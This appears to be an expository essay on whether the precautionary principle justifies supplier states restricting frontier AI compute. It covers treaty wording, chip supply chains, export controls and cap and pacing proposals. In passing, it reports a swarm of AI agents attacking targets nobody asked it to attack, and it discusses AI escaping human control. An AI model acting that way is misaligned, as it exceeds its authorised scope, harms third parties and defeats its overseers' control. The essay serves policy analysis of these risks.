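# The precautionary principle as a case for restricting AI compute worldwide

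## What the precautionary principle is and how a few states can limit AI compute

The precautionary principle is the idea that people may act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. It developed in environmental law and now appears in several international treaties and in European Union law. People now apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence, where it concerns compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers often measure compute in total floating-point operations (FLOP). Today's most capable systems need frontier compute, meaning very large numbers of specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Firms in a handful of states make those chips and the machines used to manufacture them, so the governments of those states could together limit everyone else's supply. The question is whether precaution would justify such limits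 before anyone has shown catastrophic harm.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Precautionary rules are worded in many ways, but most share three elements, according to the entry *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The harm condition sets how bad the threatened outcome must be, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of the threat there must be, and the remedy sets what people must then do. The rule applies once the harm and knowledge conditions, which together form the trigger, are both met.

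Suppose someone comes home from the woods with a mushroom she cannot identify. The possible harm is fatal poisoning, the evidence is only that some mushrooms of roughly this shape are deadly, and the remedy is to throw it away. Few people would want a laboratory report first, partly because throwing it away means losing only a side dish.

With asbestos, regulators set the knowledge condition too high. For years they discounted the danger because nobody had scientific proof that the fibres caused lung disease. The harm was always grave enough to meet the harm condition, but when proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A precautionary rule would have kept the same harm condition, accepted weaker evidence and limited exposure earlier.

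Each part can vary independently. A rule might require only slight evidence and impose only a duty to report, or require strong evidence and impose a ban. Some philosophers read the principle as a rule about what to believe when evidence is thin, and others as a rule about procedure, such as who has to prove what. The case for restricting compute depends on reading it as at least a guide to action, since the conclusion is that governments may act.

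### From German clean-air law to the treaties

Histories of the precautionary principle usually start in West Germany in the 1970s. Forests were declining and the sea was polluted, and lawmakers banned certain substances they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive. The Germans called the idea *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance, and English-speaking writers translated it as "precautionary principle". In 1979 the philosopher Hans Jonas extended the idea from pollution to technology in general. He argued that because modern technology had made human actions more far-reaching, ethics had to consider their distant effects, including effects on whether human life continues.

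On 28 October 1982 the United Nations adopted the World Charter for Nature by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. Under the Charter, activities should not go ahead if people do not fully understand their possible adverse effects. The United States cast the only vote against. In later negotiations American diplomats preferred "precautionary approach" to "precautionary principle", because a court can enforce a principle of law.

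Later texts state the principle differently. The Rio Declaration of 1992 only stops governments from citing scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at a meeting in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 lets a country refuse a shipment of living modified organisms without certainty that they would do harm. That is already a precautionary limit on trade, but the importing country imposes it to protect itself, whereas exporting countries would impose a limit on chips. One survey found fourteen formulations of the principle in treaties and declarations, so anyone who argues from it has to specify which one they mean.

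### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish three situations by what the decision-maker knows. Under *risk*, she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, she knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under *ignorance*, she does not know all the possible outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes nearly the same distinctions, but it also counts partial or imprecise probabilities as uncertainty.

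The woman with the mushroom faces a risk if a survey of the wood has found that one mushroom in fifty is deadly. She faces uncertainty if she knows only that hers is either edible or deadly. She is in ignorance if it belongs to a species nobody has described, with effects nobody has thought to look for.

The standard method of choice works only under risk. For an option with outcomes worth *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, which occur with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it computes the expected value

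*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

and recommends the option with the highest total. Without the probabilities there is no total to compare. Precautionary principles are one proposal for filling that gap.

Much of the dispute over precaution depends on whether AI is classed as a matter of risk, uncertainty or ignorance, and the right class is not obvious. Researchers have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but their estimates rest on judgement because there are no past cases to count. Someone who trusts the estimates can treat AI as a risk and calculate with them, while someone who doesn't will call it uncertainty, or even ignorance, arguing that a system more capable than its makers could fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

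### Why control runs through chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data, algorithms and trained AI systems are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models, the numbers that make up a trained system, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Export authorities see little of such transfers and, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to detect violations. Chips are easier to monitor because they have to be physically shipped.

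*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make compute a good point of control. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold from a buyer. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

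Compute is quantifiable because the total operations in a job equal the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the running time in seconds, times the share of the chips' capacity that the job uses. Ten thousand chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% of capacity, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows what hardware is in a building can therefore calculate an upper limit on what its owner could have trained there, without reading any code.

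This control is much stronger over training than over use. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor far smaller installations.

### The supplier states

A supplier state is a country whose firms make an input to advanced AI chips that buyers cannot easily replace, so the country can withhold it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names five: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

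Making a single chip involves all of them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). American firms also lead in chip-design software. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them onto silicon wafers. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Before printing, the wafer is coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Three Japanese firms (JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo) dominate its supply, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it, made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC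 joins the processor and memory into a working unit.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares, to measure how concentrated these steps are. A single seller gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal sellers give 4 × 25² = 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table gives the values as of July 2026, with two less concentrated markets at the bottom for comparison.

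| Step | Leading share | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme-ultraviolet scanners | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm of three) | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| AI chips, by designer | 86% (one firm) | no index |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | no index |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
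| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |

The figure for Taiwan's share of fabrication comes from 2021 research and is only a rough guide, but the rest of the pattern is clear enough. A government that wanted to limit AI through the companies that offer models would have to deal with about a dozen of them, whereas only one company supplies scanners. Even the nuclear trade is less concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear supplier countries control. A rejected buyer also could not easily go elsewhere. All three memory makers are effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic,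 Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes control of such bottlenecks as a form of power that does not derive directly from military superiority.

China is not among the five, but it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which Akimitsu counts among the inputs to chips. China began requiring licences to export gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Read literally, the definition of a supplier state probably covers China too, at least until other countries build refineries, which they could do because gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores.

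Researchers disagree about how long the five will keep their position. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts little change for the foreseeable future because the chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expresses less confidence, citing evidence that some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

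### Export licences and foreign-made goods

Governments usually refuse supply by denying an export licence, which is permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. They publish lists of controlled items with technical specifications, and a firm whose product matches an entry may have to apply for a licence before shipping it. According to SIPRI, catch-all controls extend this requirement to unlisted items bound for certain uses, such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

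Officials reviewing an export licence application usually start with a presumption for or against approving it. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes a presumption of denial for sales to companies on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the United States regards as acting against its interests. Officials can change this presumption without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that issues these licences, moved certain advanced chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

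Most of the factories in the chain are outside the United States, but American rules can still apply to their products. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the export regulations, provides two main routes, one of which depends on content. A foreign-made product generally falls under US rules if controlled American components account for more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of the most heavily sanctioned countries. A $100,000 server with $30,000 worth of these components is therefore covered wherever it goes, while one with $20,000 worth is covered only if it is going to a country in the sanctioned group. For some chipmaking equipment, there is no minimum.

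The other route depends on how a factory made the product. Under the foreign direct product rules, an item with no American parts can still come under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. In the clearest case, BIS extended the rule in 2020 to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A factory in Taiwan that used American equipment was then subject to US export rules when it made chips for Huawei. Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

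Besides relying on its legal reach, Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own. The resulting system serves national security and mainly targets China. BIS widened it again in November 2026 to cover data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

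A precautionary compute restriction would have a different purpose and a wider scope. The term covers any rule that limits who may obtain or use frontier compute, from licensing to a global cap. Export licences could implement only part of such a policy, because they govern only what crosses a border. An American company that trains a model in Texas on chips it bought at home needs no export licence. To limit everyone's access, supplier states would have to restrict their own firms as well. The regime Barnett describes does this by prohibiting training runs above a set amount of compute, moving large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and having states verify each other's compliance.

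### The argument in five premises

The precautionary case for such a restriction runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. Proof of the danger may come too late for anyone to act on it.
3. A compute restriction would lower the risk.
4. The restriction's own costs and dangers do not defeat the case for it.
5. Supplier states may impose the restriction on everyone.

*Conclusion:* supplier states are justified in limiting everyone's access to frontier compute before anyone has shown catastrophic harm.

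Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is a factual question, but the premise that it "may" do so is easy to grant, because almost anything may happen. How likely or well supported the danger must be before governments act is a value judgement, which belongs in the knowledge condition of whichever precautionary rule one adopts.

The claim about late proof is also factual. Barnett supports it by arguing that governments may be unable to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and that once a dangerous model exists, no state could easily convince its rivals that it had deleted every copy. This is a forecast, and evidence of good early warning signs would weaken it.

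The claim that a restriction would lower the risk is a factual one, and it may stop being true as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a developer could reach the same capability with a ninth of the original compute on the slowest estimate, and with 1/3,600 of it on the fastest. A fixed limit that holds back dangerous systems today might therefore not do so for long.

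The premise about the downsides of a restriction mixes facts with values. Economists and engineers can try to estimate how much a restriction would delay useful applications or encourage other countries to build their own chips. But two people who agree on every estimate could still disagree about how to weigh a fairly certain loss of benefits against a catastrophe of unknown probability. That is a moral question, and the answer depends largely on which version of the precautionary principle one chooses.

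The last premise is that a few governments are entitled to refuse AI compute to everyone else, even though most of the people affected have no vote in those countries. The supply chain explains why these governments are able to refuse. Whether they are entitled to is a moral and legal question that evidence about the dangers of AI could not settle by itself.

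## Weak and strong versions, and the compute limits each would support

Advocates of precaution about AI agree that governments need not wait for proof of harm before acting, but they agree much less on what governments should do. One version of the principle would require a developer to fill in a form before a large training run, while another would require supplier states to stop selling frontier compute to anyone. Much of this difference comes from a few words in the principle's two most quoted texts.

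### The wording of Rio and Wingspread

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration (1992), governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

Principle 15 is worded as a double negative, and it requires less than it seems to. It only bars governments from using a lack of proof of danger as a reason for delay. A government can refuse to cap compute without breaking the principle if its reason is that a cap would cost too much or would not work.

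In 1987, ministers from the North Sea countries similarly accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" showed a causal link. The UN climate convention of 1992 nearly repeats the Rio Declaration and adds that measures should secure their benefits "at the lowest possible cost".

The Wingspread Statement (1998) calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not established every cause and effect. It does not require the threats to be serious or irreversible, and it omits the condition about cost. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity instead of the public.

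That burden matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody can tell whether a planned training run is dangerous, it goes ahead under Rio unless a government chooses to step in, but it is blocked under Wingspread because the developer cannot show that it is safe.

A practical argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the proponent is usually best placed to produce the information. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener supports the reversal for this reason but warns that it can lead to overregulation. Cass Sunstein, also a legal scholar, adds in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the effect of the reversal depends on what the proponent has to show. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that society should prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. No engineer could meet that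 standard for a bridge, but a proponent who only has to show that a risk is below a stated level has a much better chance of succeeding.

### What Sunstein accepts and what he disputes

Sunstein arranges the versions along a continuum. The weak ones, such as Rio's, are truisms in his view, because people buckle their seatbelts and buy smoke detectors without proof that they will crash or burn, and sensible governments do the same. He still thinks the truism is useful, because people do sometimes demand certainty before they will spend anything, and well-organised private groups exploit this. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until we are sure it is a problem, and the weak principle is a reply to that view. Sunstein also mostly approves of the European Commission's guidance on precaution, under which regulators should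 examine costs and benefits.

He objects to the strong versions. He defines the strong principle as a duty to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Someone must first show that the danger is scientifically plausible, but this is easy to do, and the presumption then favours strict controls. He argues that such a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

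This definition is stricter than one that only reverses the burden of proof. A rule that restricts an activity until its proponents show an acceptably low risk is still a strong precautionary principle, even though the burden it sets may be light. Whether Sunstein's objection applies to a compute restriction therefore depends on how much developers would have to prove.

### Stewart's four types

"Weak" and "strong" are the ends of a range, and most proposals for AI fall between them. The environmental lawyer Richard Stewart divided the range into four types, which Sunstein reproduces. They could apply, for example, to a factory that discharges a new solvent into a river when nobody knows whether the solvent harms fish.

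1. *Nonpreclusion.* Lack of scientific certainty should not stop authorities from regulating an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm. The authorities may act on the solvent now, but nothing obliges them to.
2. *Margin of safety.* Authorities should hold the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. If no fish have suffered at 100 grams a day, the limit might be 10 grams.
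3. *Best available technology.* The factory must fit the best filter on the market, unless it can show that the solvent presents no appreciable risk.
4. *Prohibitory.* The factory must stop discharging altogether, unless it can show the same thing.

Nonpreclusion only rules out a bad reason for inaction, while the other types require authorities to act. Only the best-available-technology and prohibitory types shift the burden of proof to the factory. A margin of safety can be very strict without requiring the factory to prove anything, because the authority sets the limit.

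Sunstein takes from Stewart's scheme the idea that a precautionary rule separately specifies how much uncertainty triggers it and which tool the regulator then uses. There could be as many versions of the principle as there are tools. His examples include an information-disclosure version, which requires anyone who exposes people to a potential risk to tell them about it, and a version that relies on economic incentives. He also warns that the tool may not suit the problem. A food label helps shoppers because they can buy something else, but people who read a developer's safety report can't opt out of a catastrophe.

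### From pollution to chips

An environmental regulator deals with the polluter directly, but a supplier state can reach a foreign developer only through the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment. A precautionary rule therefore has to impose requirements on both the seller's government and the buyer. The table pairs each of Stewart's types with the compute measure that fits it best.

| Type | Compute measure | What the supplier state does | What a buyer abroad does |
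| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonpreclusion | Reporting of large training runs | Collects reports from its own firms and makes reporting a condition of chip sales | Declares its large clusters and training runs |
| Margin of safety | A compute threshold below the level thought dangerous | Sets the threshold, applies it at home, and withholds chips that would let a buyer exceed it | Stays below the threshold, however good its safeguards are |
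| Best available technology | Licences with safety conditions | Decides which safeguards are the best available, inspects, and sells to every buyer that adopts them | Adopts the safeguards and admits inspectors |
| Prohibitory | A ban until developers show safety | Refuses frontier compute to everyone, its own firms included, and judges any evidence of safety | Goes without, or convinces a foreign government that its project is safe |

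The pairing in the top row is looser than the others because nonpreclusion permits all four measures. Reporting is the cheapest of them, and so the easiest to defend as cost-effective.

A threshold would stop large projects however careful the developer is and leave smaller ones unchecked, so a careful developer with a large project would prefer a licence, while a careless developer with a small project would prefer a threshold. Licences also share a weakness with pollution rules that require the best available filter. A factory can comply with such a rule even if the best filter on the market is poor, and a developer could likewise hold a valid licence by using the best safeguards available while still running a serious risk.

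### Caps and moratoria

The best-known early proposal for a global cap dates from October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Andrea Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes that only a single international laboratory, MAGIC (the Multinational AGI Consortium), should train systems with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of capacity, would reach that limit in just under three days.

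Miotti also proposes a "danger threshold" below the cap, but gives no number for it. To train a system between the threshold and the cap, a company would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. Developers working below the threshold would face no new restrictions. One large country would introduce a national cap and others would join by treaty. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on advanced hardware.

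Under the voluntary policies that AI companies began adopting in 2023, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and keep scaling up until a test finds some. Miotti's main argument is that this in effect puts the burden of proof on auditors, who have to show that a system is dangerous, whereas in other high-risk industries the company has to show that its plans are safe. American nuclear regulators, for instance, set a numerical limit on the extra cancer risk that a reactor may impose on people living nearby, and the builder must show that the plant stays within it. For AI, Miotti suggests a developer might have to show that its system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000.

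The physicist Anthony Aguirre also proposed a hard cap, but his training limit is a thousand times higher. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model to 10²⁰ operations per second. The same ten thousand chips would need nearly eight years to reach that training limit.

The most detailed scheme is the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has three bands:

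- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to hand over its code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

For models that already exist, the draft limits further training to 10²³ FLOP. It also requires owners to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. Working at half capacity, the largest legal unmonitored cluster would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

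MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was already below the state of the art when the group proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. The researchers chose this figure because they did not expect models below it to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time and wanted a buffer against better algorithms. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. As a precedent for a limit below current practice, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warship size forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships.

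Advocates of stopping early give two main reasons. The first is that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. The second is that chips keep spreading and will become harder for inspectors to track. Both reasons concern the problems caused by delay and would hold even if the chance of disaster were fairly small.

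The draft combines several of Stewart's types. The 10²⁴ line is a margin of safety, and the band below it works like a licensing requirement. The conditions for lifting the restrictions are prohibitory. Governments might lift them once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and broadly agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. The treaty's definitions go further and include a presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The draft allows exceptions, with approval, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

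This treaty would place substantial limits on supplier states. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Netherlands would need permission from both governments before ASML could ship a scanner, even to another member. Buyers in countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips.

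Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focus on the mechanisms a cap would need. They suggest chips with a built-in ceiling on operations, a global register of hardware, and production quotas to go with export controls. They defend measuring compute on the ground that tests for dangerous capabilities can find only the dangers that testers have thought of. This argument treats AI as a case of what decision theorists call ignorance. It supports a limit that does not depend on a list of outcomes, but it does not help in choosing the number. They would leave that choice to an expert panel with the power to revise the number quickly.

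### Proposals to slow the pace

In 2026 much of the debate moved from stopping AI development to slowing it. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, quote its central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories name no threshold and no length of delay. They want governments to have the means to slow development before anyone knows whether they will be needed. This is an almost purely nonpreclusion position, and it would not yet place any requirements on buyers abroad.

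Lifland and colleagues offer four tentative ways for the United States to fill in the detail:

- *A temporary pause* on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running models for customers.
- *Minimum shares of compute.* A company might have to devote 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety work that it publishes, which would leave 5% for everything else.
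- *An age limit.* Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- *A ceiling on risk*, which independent assessors would estimate. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month.

In Stewart's scheme, the pause is a short prohibition. The compute shares have no close counterpart there, because they limit how a company uses its chips however dangerous the result is. Lifland and colleagues think the risk ceiling would be best if governments could run it competently, but they doubt that would be easy. Their example ceiling of 1% a month is also looser than it sounds, because a company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year.

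Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of pacing, is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. In June he called for mandatory testing of advanced models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have done catastrophic damage. He is asking for action on the basis of a plausible mechanism, before serious harm has happened.

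In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no safety or security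 incident caused the delay.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by November Amodei preferred to let an agency block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer, while a compute limit only slows them down. The agency could block a model's training as well as its release, which makes the proposal close to a licence with safety conditions.

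The effect on a foreign buyer depends on the country. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, so a Chinese developer that adopted every safeguard on the agency's list would still be unable to buy them. Those controls rest on national security and rivalry between states, and the precautionary argument for pacing does not by itself support them.

### Where the proposals fall

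| Proposal | Main limit | Closest type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None yet; governments develop the tools for one | Nonpreclusion |
| Amodei: waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Margin of safety, measured in time |
| Parekh on Amodei's capability thresholds | An agency blocks models that lack matching safeguards | Best available technology |
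| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A revisable compute ceiling | Margin of safety |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ operations per second for running | Prohibitory above a high threshold |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP, with evidence of safety above a lower line | Prohibitory |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed from 10²² | Margin of safety for the number, prohibitory for lifting it |

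These plans are mostly precautionary but don't appeal to the precautionary principle. Miotti and the MIRI researchers don't name it and take their models from nuclear safety and arms control. Amodei uses the word "prudence". The legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden do invoke the principle by name, to argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Anyone defending one of the caps on precautionary grounds therefore has to say which version of the principle they are using, because whoever proposed the cap usually has not.

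### Why the weak version cannot choose between them

Every proposal in the table is compatible with Rio, and so is adopting none of them, provided the government has a better reason than the lack of proof. Only the words "cost-effective" in Principle 15 could narrow the choice, and they can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, a measure is cost-effective if it reaches a given level of protection more cheaply than the alternatives. The climate convention's reference to the lowest possible cost supports this reading. But the rule doesn't specify how much protection the world needs, so somebody still has to decide that.

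On the wide reading, a measure is cost-effective if its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A reporting rule that costs 1 unit and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points passes, because the reduction is worth 2 units. A global cap that costs 50 units passes if it lowers the probability by 10 points, which is worth 100 units, but fails if it lowers it by only 2 points, which is worth 20. Two governments could therefore accept the weak principle and agree on every cost, yet one could adopt only a reporting rule and the other a worldwide cap because they disagree about how much the cap would lower the probability. This reading also fits the weak principle awkwardly, because the principle is meant for cases where science cannot settle the danger, and comparing benefits with costs requires probabilities that may be missing in those cases.

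Sunstein suggests a partial remedy: match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. The debate over AI has roughly followed this path. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recalls that the company supported state laws requiring developers to describe their safety practices, and says that transparency alone is no longer enough. But the weak principle doesn't supply a scale for matching responses to evidence, and people who agree on a scale can still disagree about where the current evidence falls on it.

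Amodei's waiting period has already provoked that kind of disagreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that AI is six model generations away from escaping human control. Anthropic's 14 days per generation would then add up to 84 days, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 360 to 540. This calculation favors the waiting period because it assumes that no progress happens during the wait. Häggström thinks that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Both men accept that the danger justifies acting before there is proof, but they disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and what stopping alone would achieve, two questions that the Rio Declaration does not address.

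The strong version requires supplier states to restrict frontier compute until developers show that it is safe, but it is unclear what would count as showing this. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to give affirmative evidence of safety. A reactor builder can meet a reversed burden of proof because engineers have agreed methods for estimating how reactors fail. Until AI developers have similar methods, a rule that formally lets them earn permission would in practice be a ban.

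## How much evidence is enough before harm has been shown

Before a developer has to show that a training run is safe, somebody has to give a reason to think it might be dangerous. The knowledge condition of the trigger is how good that reason must be, and the best-known texts barely specify it. The European Environment Agency criticizes other definitions of the precautionary principle for this, because the strength of evidence that justifies precaution differs from case to case.

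### Four possible thresholds

People who argue about AI rely on at least four different thresholds, often without naming them. From the easiest to meet to the hardest, they are:

- *Bare possibility.* Nobody can rule the catastrophe out. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. A rule with this threshold would apply to everything.
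- *A credible causal account.* Somebody can describe how the harm would come about, and each step fits what scientists already know. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had an account of how the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They looked into it and thought it very unlikely.
- *Expert probability estimates.* People who know the field put the probability above some agreed figure.
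- *Measured dangerous capability.* Testers have observed an AI system doing something that a catastrophe would require, such as helping a novice to make a virus. Acting at this point is still precaution, because nobody has been hurt.

Häggström argues that engineers could build, perhaps soon, a machine far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. He also argues that unless they align its goals with human ones, it may pursue other goals at people's expense. He supports the claim about goals partly with laboratory findings in which existing systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts. This evidence shows more than a bare possibility of harm, but it does not establish how likely the harm is.

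### Price's sliding scale

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the threshold for evidence should depend on how bad the outcome would be. The more disastrous a failure, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms and criminal courts. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so serious. In both cases, the evidence people require depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

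Price's examples can be put into numbers. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, although the agency's engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100. By the managers' figure, the expected deaths per launch were 7 × 1/100,000 = 0.00007. To keep expected deaths that low for a technology that could kill all eight billion people, the probability of that catastrophe could be no higher than about 1 in 114 trillion.

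Price doesn't go that far. His benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. At that probability, the expected number of deaths is still 800.

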